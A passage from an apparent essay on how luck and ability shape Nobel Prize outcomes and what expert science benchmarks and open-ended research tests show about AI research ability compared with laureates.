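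Some prize-winning work was done independently by more than one person. Richard Feynman, Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga shared the 1965 physics prize for a theory of how light and matter interact. Each had reached it by his own route, and Tomonaga had started in wartime Japan, cut off from the other two.

Sometimes a discovery is made several times before anyone notices. Hagen describes one example, the theory of how light scatters from small spheres. Alfred Clebsch worked out much of the mathematics in 1861. Ludvig Lorenz published a full treatment in 1890, but in a little-read journal, and he died soon afterwards. Three more physicists worked on the problem between 1906 and 1908. The theory is now named after one of them, Gustav Mie, largely because he wrote the equations in a form that suited numerical calculation.

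Ogburn and Thomas thought that inventions become more or less inevitable once the necessary parts exist. The numbers don't support anything so strong. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price compared scientists to blindfolded people picking apples from a tree. Several hands may reach for the same apple, while other apples get none. If hands land at random, with an average of *m* per apple, then the ratio of apples with two hands to apples with three is 3/*m*. Merton's 179 and 51 give an *m* of about 0.85. In that case 21 per cent of the apples would have two or more hands on them, 36 per cent would have one, and 43 per cent would have none. So multiples can be common even when scientists are missing many of the discoveries within their reach, as Amodei believes they did with CRISPR. (Merton's cases aren't a random sample, so the percentages are only rough.)

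When several scientists make the same discovery independently, that doesn't show that anyone could have made it. Merton and Elinor Barber found that 30 other scientists had, between them, independently made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries. Merton concluded that a genius does alone what would otherwise take many less gifted people. That seems about right for laureates too. Their discoveries probably required someone very able, but seldom one particular person, and the prize usually went to whoever got there first.

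### Waiting for the prize

Alfred Nobel's will asked for prizes for work done "during the preceding year", but the committees also want to know that a discovery has held up. The two aims clash, as Lindahl points out in *Science Has Partly Outgrown Nobel's Vision Of The Prizes*, because original work often meets resistance at first. Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, measured how much longer the wait has become:

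| Prize | Within 10 years of the discovery, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | More than 20 years later, before 1940 | More than 20 years later, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

In the decade to 2023, the average wait between discovery and prize was 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*. The 2026 science winners had waited two to four decades (Shoba, 2026, *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries*).

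The committees don't consider the dead, so when the wait is long, winning depends partly on living long enough. Someone who makes a discovery at 45 and would win 30 years later has to live to 75. Roughly a quarter of Americans aged 45 don't, though scientists probably live longer than average. Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray images helped to reveal the structure of DNA, died at 37 in 1958, four years before three men won the medicine prize for that discovery. Ralph Steinman died three days before the announcement of the 2011 medicine prize and kept his share only because the committee hadn't known he was dead.

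Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues extrapolated the exponential trend and found that by 2100 most potential laureates in physics and chemistry would die before they could win. But Santo Fortunato, one of the team, told Nature that "it has to stop at some point".

The wait also depends on the kind of discovery. Some scientists observe something before anyone understands what it is, while others predict something before anyone has seen it. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) found that committees took more than twice as long to award the prize after a discovery was complete when observation came first. So two equally able scientists can have quite different chances of living to receive the prize.

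If the wait for a prize has grown because scientists now make more great discoveries than the committees can reward, the committees must choose among many equally deserving people, and their choice is more arbitrary. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues reject this explanation and suspect that breakthroughs in physics have become rarer. They point out that the committees still reward some major discoveries quickly, such as graphene. But a committee with a long backlog could also reward an obvious winner early, so quick prizes don't rule out the first explanation.

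### Families, teachers and instruments

Most laureates came from privileged families. In *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences*, Novosad, Asher and colleagues (2024) identified the occupations of the fathers of 715 winners in the sciences and economics, and used census data to rank each occupation by income and education. The average winner's father had an occupation at the 87th percentile for income and the 90th for education. Professors, physicians and scientists were at least 100 times as common among the fathers as in the population.

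The richest tenth of families produced 67 per cent of the winners. If the other nine tenths had done so at the same rate, there would have been about 6.7 times as many scientists of that standard. This assumes that children in all families are equally likely to be born with the necessary talent. The obvious objection is that able parents tend to get well-paid jobs and may pass on some of their ability through their genes.

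Novosad and colleagues have several replies, and the best two compare winners across time and between countries. The average winner's father has fallen from about the 92nd income percentile in 1900 to the 85th today, much too fast for genetic change to explain. When they ranked families against the world's population instead of their own country's, the average winner came from the 95th percentile, and this had barely changed since 1901. Genes can't plausibly explain why so few winners grew up in poor countries. They probably do explain part of the gap between rich and poor families within a country, so 6.7 is best treated as an upper estimate for that gap. *Making the most of world talent for science?*, which covers Nobel and Fields winners, found a smaller but still large effect. Having parents in the most favoured occupations more than doubled a person's chance of becoming a top researcher.

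Sex has also affected who wins. Only about 4 per cent of the winners in Novosad and colleagues' data are women, and they came from even more privileged families than the men. Part of the imbalance arises because fewer women than men were in the field when the prize-winning work was done. *Women and the Nobel Prize in the sciences* (2026) allows for this by comparing winners with the field 15 years before each award. In 2019, the same team found that women in all three sciences and in economics won less often than expected from their share of the field.

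Teachers are another advantage. Zuckerman found that 48 of 92 American laureates had worked under an older laureate as students or junior colleagues. This could mean that great scientists teach something valuable, such as a sense of which problems are ready to be solved, or that they attract and select the best students. Zuckerman thought both were true. *How to win a Nobel prize* (Hasnain, 2024) quotes an analysis by Nature in which 702 of 736 winners belong to a single "academic family", connected through teachers and students. This is more striking but weaker evidence, because any two academics will probably turn out to be connected if the links can go back far enough. The figure would be more informative alongside the same calculation for scientists who didn't win.

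The evidence that access to instruments helps decide who wins is mostly anecdotal, but some of the anecdotes are strong. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were using a sensitive radio antenna that Bell Labs had built for satellite communication, and they couldn't get rid of a faint hiss. About 50 kilometres away in Princeton, Robert Dicke's group had worked out that the Big Bang should have left radiation behind and was building a receiver to look for it. Dicke's group explained the hiss to Penzias and Wilson, who won a share of the 1978 physics prize. Dicke never won. Their prize is not good evidence that they were better physicists than Dicke.

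### The Matthew effect and the forty-first chair

In 1968 Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of recognized scientists to receive more recognition, after the line in Matthew's Gospel that everyone who has will be given more. When two scientists make the same discovery, or a famous one and an unknown one write a paper together, the famous one tends to get the credit. People also judge work more kindly when they know someone famous wrote it. Credit brings money and students, which help produce the next discovery.

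The effects of luck and resources are hard to separate from ability, since famous scientists are often better. The cleanest evidence comes from a 2018 study by Thijs Bol and colleagues, cited in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), which compared scientists who had only just won a grant competition with those who had only just lost. Judges had rated the two groups almost equally, but the narrow winners later received more than twice as much funding, partly because the losers applied less often afterwards. The study shows that one lucky decision can affect a scientist's later funding, but not that the extra money produces better discoveries.

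Merton also borrowed the idea of the "forty-first chair". The French Academy has only forty seats, so in every generation it leaves out some writers as good as its members, including Descartes and Molière. For centuries, people have imagined these writers in a forty-first seat. Merton argued that the Nobel Prize also leaves out scientists as good as its winners, such as Gilbert Lewis, who explained how atoms bond by sharing electrons, and Oswald Avery, who led the team that showed that genes are made of DNA.

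Many less famous scientists may also have done prize-worthy work without winning. *Work honored by Nobel prizes clusters heavily in a few scientific fields* (2020), by John Ioannidis and colleagues, examined the key papers behind the science prizes of 1995 to 2017. For the median prize-winning paper, 435 others from about the same time had more citations. Many of those were probably useful methods or reviews rather than great discoveries, but if even a few per cent were comparable to the winning paper, a lot of work of that quality went without a prize.

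### Three winners at most

The committees can name no more than three people per prize, and often more than three deserve it. Six people shared the 2013 Brain Prize for inventing and refining optogenetics, but only three of them received the 2026 Nobel Prize for it (The Irish Times, *Trio awarded Nobel Prize in medicine for research on mysteries of brain*, 2026). Francis Halzen alone won the 2026 physics prize for IceCube, which uses a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice to detect particles called neutrinos, although hundreds of people built and ran it.

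Timing, resources and prize rules all affected who won a Nobel Prize for the theory behind the Higgs boson, a particle connected with how other particles get their mass. In 1964 six theorists published versions of the theory in three separate papers, one by Robert Brout and François Englert, one by Peter Higgs, and one by Tom Kibble and two colleagues. Experiments confirmed the particle only in 2012, after CERN had built a 27-kilometre accelerator. Brout had died in 2011, which made him ineligible. Englert and Higgs won the 2013 physics prize. Up to three people can share the prize, but the committee did not give the remaining place to Kibble or either of his colleagues.

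The prize also favours some fields over others. Ioannidis and colleagues divided science into 114 areas and found that five, including particle physics and cell biology, accounted for more than half of the prizes. A geologist or ecologist is much less likely to win than an equally gifted researcher in one of those five areas.

Sometimes the committee's judgement, rather than a rule, keeps a scientist out. Lise Meitner is probably the best-known case. She and the chemist Otto Hahn worked together in Berlin for about 30 years, and in 1934 she persuaded him to join her in studying what happens when neutrons hit uranium. In July 1938 she fled from the Nazis to Sweden. That December Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in the uranium they had bombarded, and Hahn wrote to Meitner for an explanation. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had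 split in two and calculated how much energy this would release. The 1944 chemistry prize went to Hahn alone.

If "a Nobel laureate" is the standard for scientific ability, it includes Hahn but not Meitner. The case against the committee's decision to leave her out looks much stronger than the case for it. Meitner had started the project, and Hahn hadn't understood his own result without her. Hahn won alone, so the limit on the number of winners didn't keep her out. In the committee's defence, it was a chemistry prize, and Hahn and Strassmann had done the decisive chemistry after Meitner left. But that doesn't explain why she never won the physics prize, although scientists nominated her more than 40 times for one prize or the other.

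Scientists whom Nobel committees overlooked, like Meitner, are probably a small part of the total talent lost. Novosad and colleagues argue that scientists must first get through many other filters, such as doctoral places and grants, and that most of the missing talent is lost at those earlier stages.

### A simulation of talent and luck

None of this evidence says how much luck matters compared with ability overall. Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018), in *Talent vs Luck*, tried to find out with a computer simulation, which received a lot of press coverage. It works like this:

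1. The program scatters 1,000 imaginary people at fixed points on a square map. Each has a talent between 0 and 1, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each starts with 10 units of capital, which stands for success.
2. It adds 500 events, half of them lucky and half unlucky, which drift around the map at random.
3. Every six months it checks who has an event next to them. An unlucky event halves a person's capital. A lucky event doubles it, but only with a probability equal to the person's talent, so someone with a talent of 0.6 benefits from 60 per cent of their lucky events.
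4. After 80 of these steps, or 40 years, it compares everyone's capital.

In a typical run of a simulation by Pluchino and colleagues, the 20 most successful people ended up with 44 per cent of all the capital. The richest had 2,560 units and an almost exactly average talent of 0.61, while the most talented, at 0.89, finished with 0.625 units. Across 100 runs, someone with a talent above 0.8 came top only 3 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that talent is necessary for great success but that luck matters more.

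*A Critical Response* argues that the conclusion is "baked into the structure" of the model, because talent makes so little difference to the odds at each step. The simulation's counts support this. In the typical run, people met an average of 1.35 lucky events in 40 years. Someone at the 95th percentile of talent (0.76) would benefit from about 1.03 of them, and someone at the 5th percentile (0.44) from about 0.59. Each event a person benefits from doubles their capital, so this difference would raise the typical person's final capital by roughly a third. The luckiest person met ten lucky events, enough to multiply capital by 1,024.

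The argument that luck matters more also contains a mistake about probability. Over 10,000 runs, the winners' talents formed a bell curve with an average of 0.667. Pluchino and colleagues say that if talent were the main cause, the curve would keep rising with talent. But it has to fall at the top, because hardly anyone has a talent of 0.9. Dividing the number of winners at each talent level by the number of people at that level shows how much talent helps. On their fitted curve, someone with a talent of 0.8 is about three times as likely to come top as someone with 0.6, and the chance keeps rising up to a talent of about 0.95.

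The economist David Henderson made a more general objection at Econlib (2018). He argued that it is a fallacy to infer that luck drives real wealth from the fact that the simulation produces a similar distribution. One reader replied that scientists confirm most theories this way, by checking their predictions. The reader is right about the logic, but the match is still weak evidence, because models with quite different mixtures of talent and luck can produce the same distribution. *Interplay of network structure and talent configuration on wealth dynamics* (2024) used a generalised version of the model and found that the dominant factor depends on how the people in it are connected.

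Challet, Pluchino and colleagues (2019), in *On the origins of extreme wealth inequality*, point out that when selection leaves a group of people with nearly equal talent, luck must decide most of the differences in their success. Professors at leading universities are such a group.

### How able is the average winner?

A simpler calculation needs only one assumption about luck. Suppose that ability and achievement both follow bell curves among scientists, and measure each in standard deviations above the average scientist. If the correlation between them is *r*, people with an achievement of *a* have an average ability of

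*r* × *a*

Unless ability and achievement are perfectly correlated, the people who achieve the most have usually had good luck as well, so their ability is less extreme than their achievement.

Take an achievement of +4, which about 32 scientists in a million reach or exceed, as a stand-in for winning a Nobel Prize. If *r* is 0.5, scientists at that level average +2 in ability. About 22,750 scientists in the million are abler than that. The answer depends heavily on *r*:

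| Correlation *r* | Average ability at an achievement of +4 | Scientists per million who are abler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.8 | 212,000 |
| 0.5 | +2.0 | 22,750 |
| 0.7 | +2.8 | 2,600 |
| 0.9 | +3.6 | 160 |
| 1.0 | +4.0 | 32 |

Nobody has measured the right value of *r*, but the career studies give a rough idea. In the Q model, the correlation between a scientist's *Q* and the impact of a single paper (both as logarithms) is the square root of the share of variation in impact that *Q* explains. That share was 18 per cent for the physicists with long careers, which makes *r* about 0.42. The figures from Janosov and colleagues give about 0.67 for astronomy and 0.70 for theoretical computer science. The correlation with a scientist's best paper could be higher, because a career offers many chances, but *Q* itself may partly reflect money and reputation. So 0.5 is a reasonable guess, though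 0.3 or 0.7 would not be surprising.

Ability can be important even when the average ability of winners is low. With an *r* of 0.5, a scientist of average ability has about one chance in 500,000 of reaching +4 in achievement. At an ability of +2 the chance is about one in 3,800, and at +4 it is about one in 95. The ablest scientists have by far the best odds, but they are so few that most winners come from the much larger group below them. The 32 ablest scientists and the 32 highest achievers would more likely than not have nobody in common.

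The arithmetic has several weaknesses. It treats ability as one number and assumes that the correlation is the same at the extremes as in the middle, where nearly all the data are. It also assumes a bell curve. Citations are far more uneven than that, although their logarithms fit a bell curve fairly well. If extreme luck is more common than a bell curve implies, the winners' average ability would be lower still. The +4 represents achievement and leaves out the chance added by the three-person limit, deaths and committee decisions, which lowers the winners' average ability further.

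### What this means for an AI

Matching a typical laureate's intellect may be easier than it sounds. If *r* is near 0.5, the average laureate is in about the top 2 per cent of scientists by ability, and thousands of researchers in every million would match an AI of that ability. Such an AI would still be remarkable, but "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" suggests something much rarer. If *r* is near 0.9, the typical laureate's ability is nearly as rare as the phrase suggests.

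But an AI at this level might well make no prize-worthy discoveries, since a human scientist with an ability of +2 almost never makes one. A lack of such discoveries would therefore be weak evidence that an AI is less able than a laureate.

If a scientist at +2 has one chance in 3,800 of an achievement at +4, then 3,800 copies of an AI at +2 should produce about one, and an AI company could easily run that many. But this assumes that each copy's luck is independent. Copies of the same model have read the same papers and would tend to have the same ideas, so many of them might make the same discovery or miss the same one.

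## What do expert-level science exams show about research ability?

Discoveries depend so much on luck that it makes sense to measure ability more directly, usually with an exam. Specialists write hard questions whose answers they already know, the AI answers them, and a program or another specialist marks the answers. Such an exam is one kind of benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is easy to repeat, and its results don't depend on the luck involved in a scientific career.

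### Three well-known exams

GPQA, released in November 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The GPQA paper called the questions "Google-proof" because skilled people from other fields got about a third of them right, even with web access and plenty of time. Specialists scored about 70 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39. Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92, which left little room to tell good models apart.

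Humanity's Last Exam followed in 2025, with about 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the day got wrong. This made the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30 per cent of the exam's official chemistry and biology answers were likely to be wrong.

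FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. When the research group Epoch AI launched it in late 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best recent exam for comparing AI with top scientists. Chandra and colleagues asked experts in theoretical physics for the hardest problems they could supply with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the old answer no longer helped. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and experts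 in neighbouring specialties much longer.

One problem concerns a black string, a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. It asks for the Page time, which is when the entropy of the radiation stops rising. The entropy depends on the area of the smallest suitable surface, and there are two candidates. One surface grows with time and the other stays the same, so the Page time is when their areas are equal. A solver would be expected to:

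1. Find a 2020 paper that treats a similar problem in five dimensions.
2. Adapt its equations to four dimensions.
3. Solve the new equations numerically. They have no exact solution and misbehave at the end points, so the solver needs an approximation there. The rest takes a method called shooting: guess a starting value, follow the equation to the far end, see how far it misses, and adjust the guess.
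4. Compare the two areas and give the time as a number.

This took one of the 2020 paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker AI systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without changing them.

GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly when it could search the web. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Gemini 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 21. Astra's run cost $116.28, or about $2.33 per problem. Each system took the exam only once. If the problems are a fair sample of their kind, 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89 per cent to almost 100.

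Astra at first seemed to have several more answers wrong. When the experts rechecked these, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected answer matched Astra's. The rechecking was one-sided, since nobody had the same reason to revisit answers that already agreed. Some contributors had also used AI to solve their problems, so their calculations weren't always independent of Astra's. But nobody could guess these numerical answers, so when two calculations agree on one, both are probably right.

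Astra failed only one problem, which every other system also failed. The problem gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it, and the solution involves interpreting the question's terms loosely. Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers sometimes face slightly imprecise data and have to bend a few rules to find the underlying physics.

They conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations. That seems reasonable, but no human took the whole exam, so the comparison is based on estimates of how long experts would need.

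### When the answer key is wrong

AI models appeared to do much worse on other physics exams until physicists checked the marking. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited six widely used benchmarks, mostly with physicists from Yale. On four of them, it examined 250 answers by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, that the original graders had marked wrong. In 143 cases the question or its official answer was faulty, in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and the other 12 were real physics errors.

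Some correct answers were marked wrong. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had (√6/18)*P*, which is the same number. Another question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave neither a distance nor a speed. The model replied that the question didn't give enough information to answer it, and the grader marked this wrong because the key said 33 nanoseconds.

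| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Real errors among audited rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 3 of 56 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 0 of 74 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 1 of 22 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 8 of 98 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | not comparable |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | not comparable |

The figure of 12 in 250 makes the model look somewhat better than it is. On PHYBench and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the auditors saw an answer only if the model had failed the question on up to five attempts. On a single attempt at the corrected Humanity's Last Exam questions, the model still failed about 21 per cent of the time. The auditors also found the answers difficult to sort. Two auditors reviewing the same answer disagreed 29 per cent of the time and needed a third opinion.

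The CritPt and CMT-Benchmark results are more convincing because the auditors checked every question they took on, whether or not the model had failed it, and repaired most of the faulty ones instead of dropping them. Anthropic made its own corrections to CritPt, and a different model got a similar score of 88.4 per cent.

Auditors found at least 86 faulty questions among the 202 physics questions they used from Humanity's Last Exam, so even a perfect physicist could be sure of scoring only about 57 per cent. The model's original score of 47 per cent looks better when compared with that figure instead of 100 per cent.

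The model's real errors tend to be slips in following the question. In one problem, it correctly found the three numbers it was supposed to add (48, 16 and 128), but it added their reciprocals instead in all four attempts.

### Reading laboratory data

Most laureates in chemistry and medicine did experiments, and AI does noticeably worse on exams about experimental work. In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that exams built from published figures may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations that make everyday work ambiguous.

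GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7 per cent of the available points, up from 43.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). In one task, it had to use a DNA test to pick out a bacterial colony. It told the two band patterns apart but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies on a plate and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12 per cent too high. A trained technician would probably avoid both mistakes, though even technicians miscount crowded plates.

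Running an experiment is harder still. AI Scientists' Last Exam, a benchmark from an international group of laboratories, connected seven models to two automated laboratories and let them run 4,079 real experiments. DeepTech reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimising recipes in simulation but only 16.46 on real equipment. Part of the gap may come from strict targets and the small number of attempts, but real equipment also drifts. When a dispensing error developed during one run, Claude retested an old recipe and detected that something had changed, but it kept mixing measurements from before and after.

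### Contamination

An exam score means little if the AI has already seen the answers. Contamination is the presence of a test's answers, or of later knowledge, in the data a model was trained on. Suppose that a fraction *c* of the answers has leaked and that the model would get a fraction *a* of the other questions right. Its score will be

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

If 30 per cent of the answers have leaked, a model that can solve half the questions without them will score 65 per cent. Errors in the answer key can help expose the leak, because even a perfect physicist would lose marks wherever the key is wrong. A model that scores well above that physicist has probably been exposed to the key, since there are few other ways to match so many wrong answers.

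TheoPhysEval guards against leaked answers, but models may have seen the methods in training. Without web access, Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems, many of which rely on detailed formulas from papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This isn't cheating, and knowing the literature by heart would give a physicist a real advantage. But it means that a correct answer may show skill at adapting a known method, which is a much smaller achievement than inventing one.

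Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, tried to separate recall from adaptation by asking five models to derive published results and to work out what would follow if the theory's assumptions were different. Without outside help, the models scored between 49 and 68 per cent on the published results and between 19 and 74 per cent on the altered problems. The wider range suggests that some models depend much more on familiar material than others, although the altered problems may also differ in difficulty.

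### Does the exam measure the right thing?

Even a clean exam with a perfect answer key may have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A psychologist found that the horse was instead watching the questioner, who relaxed slightly when the taps reached the right number. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a guest on Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), uses the case to warn people who test AI, and argues that adequate methods for measuring machine cognition don't yet exist.

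Today's models can calculate, but their correct answers can give a misleading impression of their reasoning. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tests 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The strongest scored above 95 per cent, but models sometimes reached the right answer through written reasoning that didn't justify it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the general problem as a short formula:

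*M* ∧ *A* → *I*

*M* is the measured score, *I* is the conclusion someone wants to draw, *A* is the extra assumptions needed to get from *M* to *I*, and ∧ means "and". If the questions are independent of the model, numerous enough and drawn fairly from some larger set, the score indicates how the model would do on more questions from that set. Any broader conclusion needs more assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

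Someone might want to conclude from TheoPhysEval that Astra has the research ability of a physics laureate. This assumes that the answers hadn't leaked, which is probably true. It also assumes that the problems resemble the calculations physicists really do, which is mostly true, though the requirement for a checkable answer favours areas such as quantum field theory. Finally, it assumes that anyone who calculates this well can do the rest of research, and the evidence for that is weak. In people, test scores and scientific achievement are only loosely related. The link could be even looser in AI, because developers can train a model intensively on problems with checkable answers without training it in anything else a physicist learns.

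### What a known answer gives away

For every exam question with a known answer, someone else has already posed the problem, judged that it is solvable and worked out what would count as finishing it. A researcher normally has to do all of that.

The discovery of nuclear fission shows how much this can matter. An exam might say that a uranium nucleus splits into barium and krypton and ask how much energy this releases. A good physics student can work out the answer, about 200 million electronvolts, but the question already includes the discovery that the nucleus splits. Hahn had only some unexplained barium, and Meitner and Frisch had to realise that the nucleus had split before there was anything to calculate.

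Chandra and colleagues describe physics similarly. Physicists construct theories, find the right questions to ask of them and turn those questions into concrete calculations, so a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in the process. If a problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is just as interesting. In their experience, current AI agents are poor at changing direction like this and, when asked for new problems, dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. Chandra and colleagues admit that they can't quantify these impressions.

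Judging whether a problem can be solved is a separate skill from solving it, and the models have a mixed record at it. GPT-5.6 Sol rightly refused to calculate the electron's flight time. Astra, without web access, wrongly dismissed two of the 50 physics problems as impossible.

Some exam writers now try to leave more of this work to the AI. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes computational biology tasks in which the AI must judge whether the data can answer the question. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory archives, gave AI agents the records that existed at the time and asked them for the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. An ordinary exam question gives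 that kind of hint just by being asked. However, the criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so the marking may penalise a different choice that was equally good. EurekaBench and TasteVal go further and test open-ended research.

### Good students and revolutionaries

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks exams reward almost the wrong kind of mind for research. In *The Einstein AI model*, a 2025 reply to Amodei, he writes that he had always been a top student who could predict what examiners wanted, but was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher who struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks people wrongly imagine Newton and Einstein as scaled-up good students, when their gift was asking questions that the textbooks and experts of their day ruled out. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath test the skill he had as a student, so he expected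 AI to produce "a country of yes-men on servers" unless developers found a way to reward models for challenging their own training data.

Wolf's historical examples are weak. Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the Zurich polytechnic, but he was 16, about two years younger than most candidates, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Anne Roe found that eminent scientists usually score extremely high on tests. But most people with very high scores never make a great discovery, which is enough to support Wolf's main point that a good exam result doesn't show that someone asks good questions.

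The best reply is that exam gains have been followed by gains in real research. Wolf's claim that language models hadn't produced any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts would be very hard to defend now. As FrontierMath scores rose towards 100 per cent, AI systems also began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, including the one about the Navier–Stokes equations. Physicists use AI agents in their research too. Chandra and colleagues cite several examples, including work by Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics.

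The reply is much stronger for mathematics than for physics. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents of the kind that had succeeded in mathematics on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them. Chandra and colleagues also find no notable breakthrough by autonomous agents in theoretical physics, despite the near-perfect exam scores. These scores are only months old, so the research may need more time. But famous mathematical conjectures resemble exam questions in that someone has already stated exactly what needs proving. John Sous, one of the Yale physicists, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), he describes the step from a confusing observation to a model of it as "very artistic" and says it is "not clear yet" whether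 AI can run research from end to end.

Wolf predicted that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' and said that this wouldn't count as a revolution. AI's mathematical successes therefore don't refute his view, but they show that a very good student can achieve far more in research than his term "yes-men" suggests.

### Which readings exams can support

Exam results are most relevant if the Nobel standard is read as a comparison of exam performance, but nobody seems to have given these exams to laureates. The 70 per cent on GPQA came from specialists answering questions in their own subjects, and a laureate taking the whole exam would probably do worse. An AI like Astra would very likely beat almost any laureate on well-posed written questions, though an experimental laureate might still do better with gels and colony plates.

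The breadth reading has the strongest support. The TheoPhysEval problems range from fluid flow to gravity, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. Most of the problems would fall outside a physics laureate's specialty, even though all of them are in physics.

For the own-field reading, exam results suggest that AI can match or beat a theorist at calculation inside the theorist's own specialty, but exams don't test whether it can choose the problem. Exam results give almost no direct support to the output reading. The TheoPhysEval answers were new, and a few might be publishable, but Chandra and colleagues had advised contributors to publish any important results themselves instead of submitting them.

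## How does AI compare with expert researchers on open-ended research?

A test of research has to leave the AI some of the choices that an exam question makes for it. In some tests the AI only proposes an idea. In others it plans a series of experiments, and in a few it has to work out what needs explaining. Testers also need human researchers for comparison, which costs far more than marking an exam.

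### Research ideas, on paper and in practice

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large blinded comparison of research ideas from AI and human experts in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They asked 49 specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, to each write a project idea on one of seven topics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. The researchers put all the ideas into one writing style to hide who had written them, and 79 specialists then scored the ideas. The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the humans' averaged 4.84. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas slightly less feasible.

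The researchers probably didn't offer their best ideas. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of their past ideas. The AI generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, but only about 200 were distinct.

In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same team had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the humans' ideas on every measure, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on several. An idea that looks original because nobody has tried it may have gone untried because it doesn't work.

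The models in these studies are long out of date, but the studies still show that expert ratings of untested ideas are weak evidence of research ability.

### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a narrower skill that they could score by results. They call it experimental taste, meaning how well a researcher picks experiments and learns from them when the problem is fixed. They keep their eight tasks, which come from AI research, secret, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages, and a fixed program trains a small language model on the selection. The score depends on how well that model predicts good text in each language, with the languages weighted equally. The pool has about 1.2 billion tokens of German but only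 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide, for example, how many times to repeat the Zulu pages and how strictly to filter the German ones.

Every researcher, human or AI, had 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a powerful AI chip. They described each experiment in words to the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results without being told whether the request came from a person or a model. If the researchers had written their own code, a model with mediocre ideas could have won by being the better programmer.

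Efficiency is a ratio of two amounts of computing time, both measured at the same score:

*efficiency* = *expert's computing time* / *AI's computing time*

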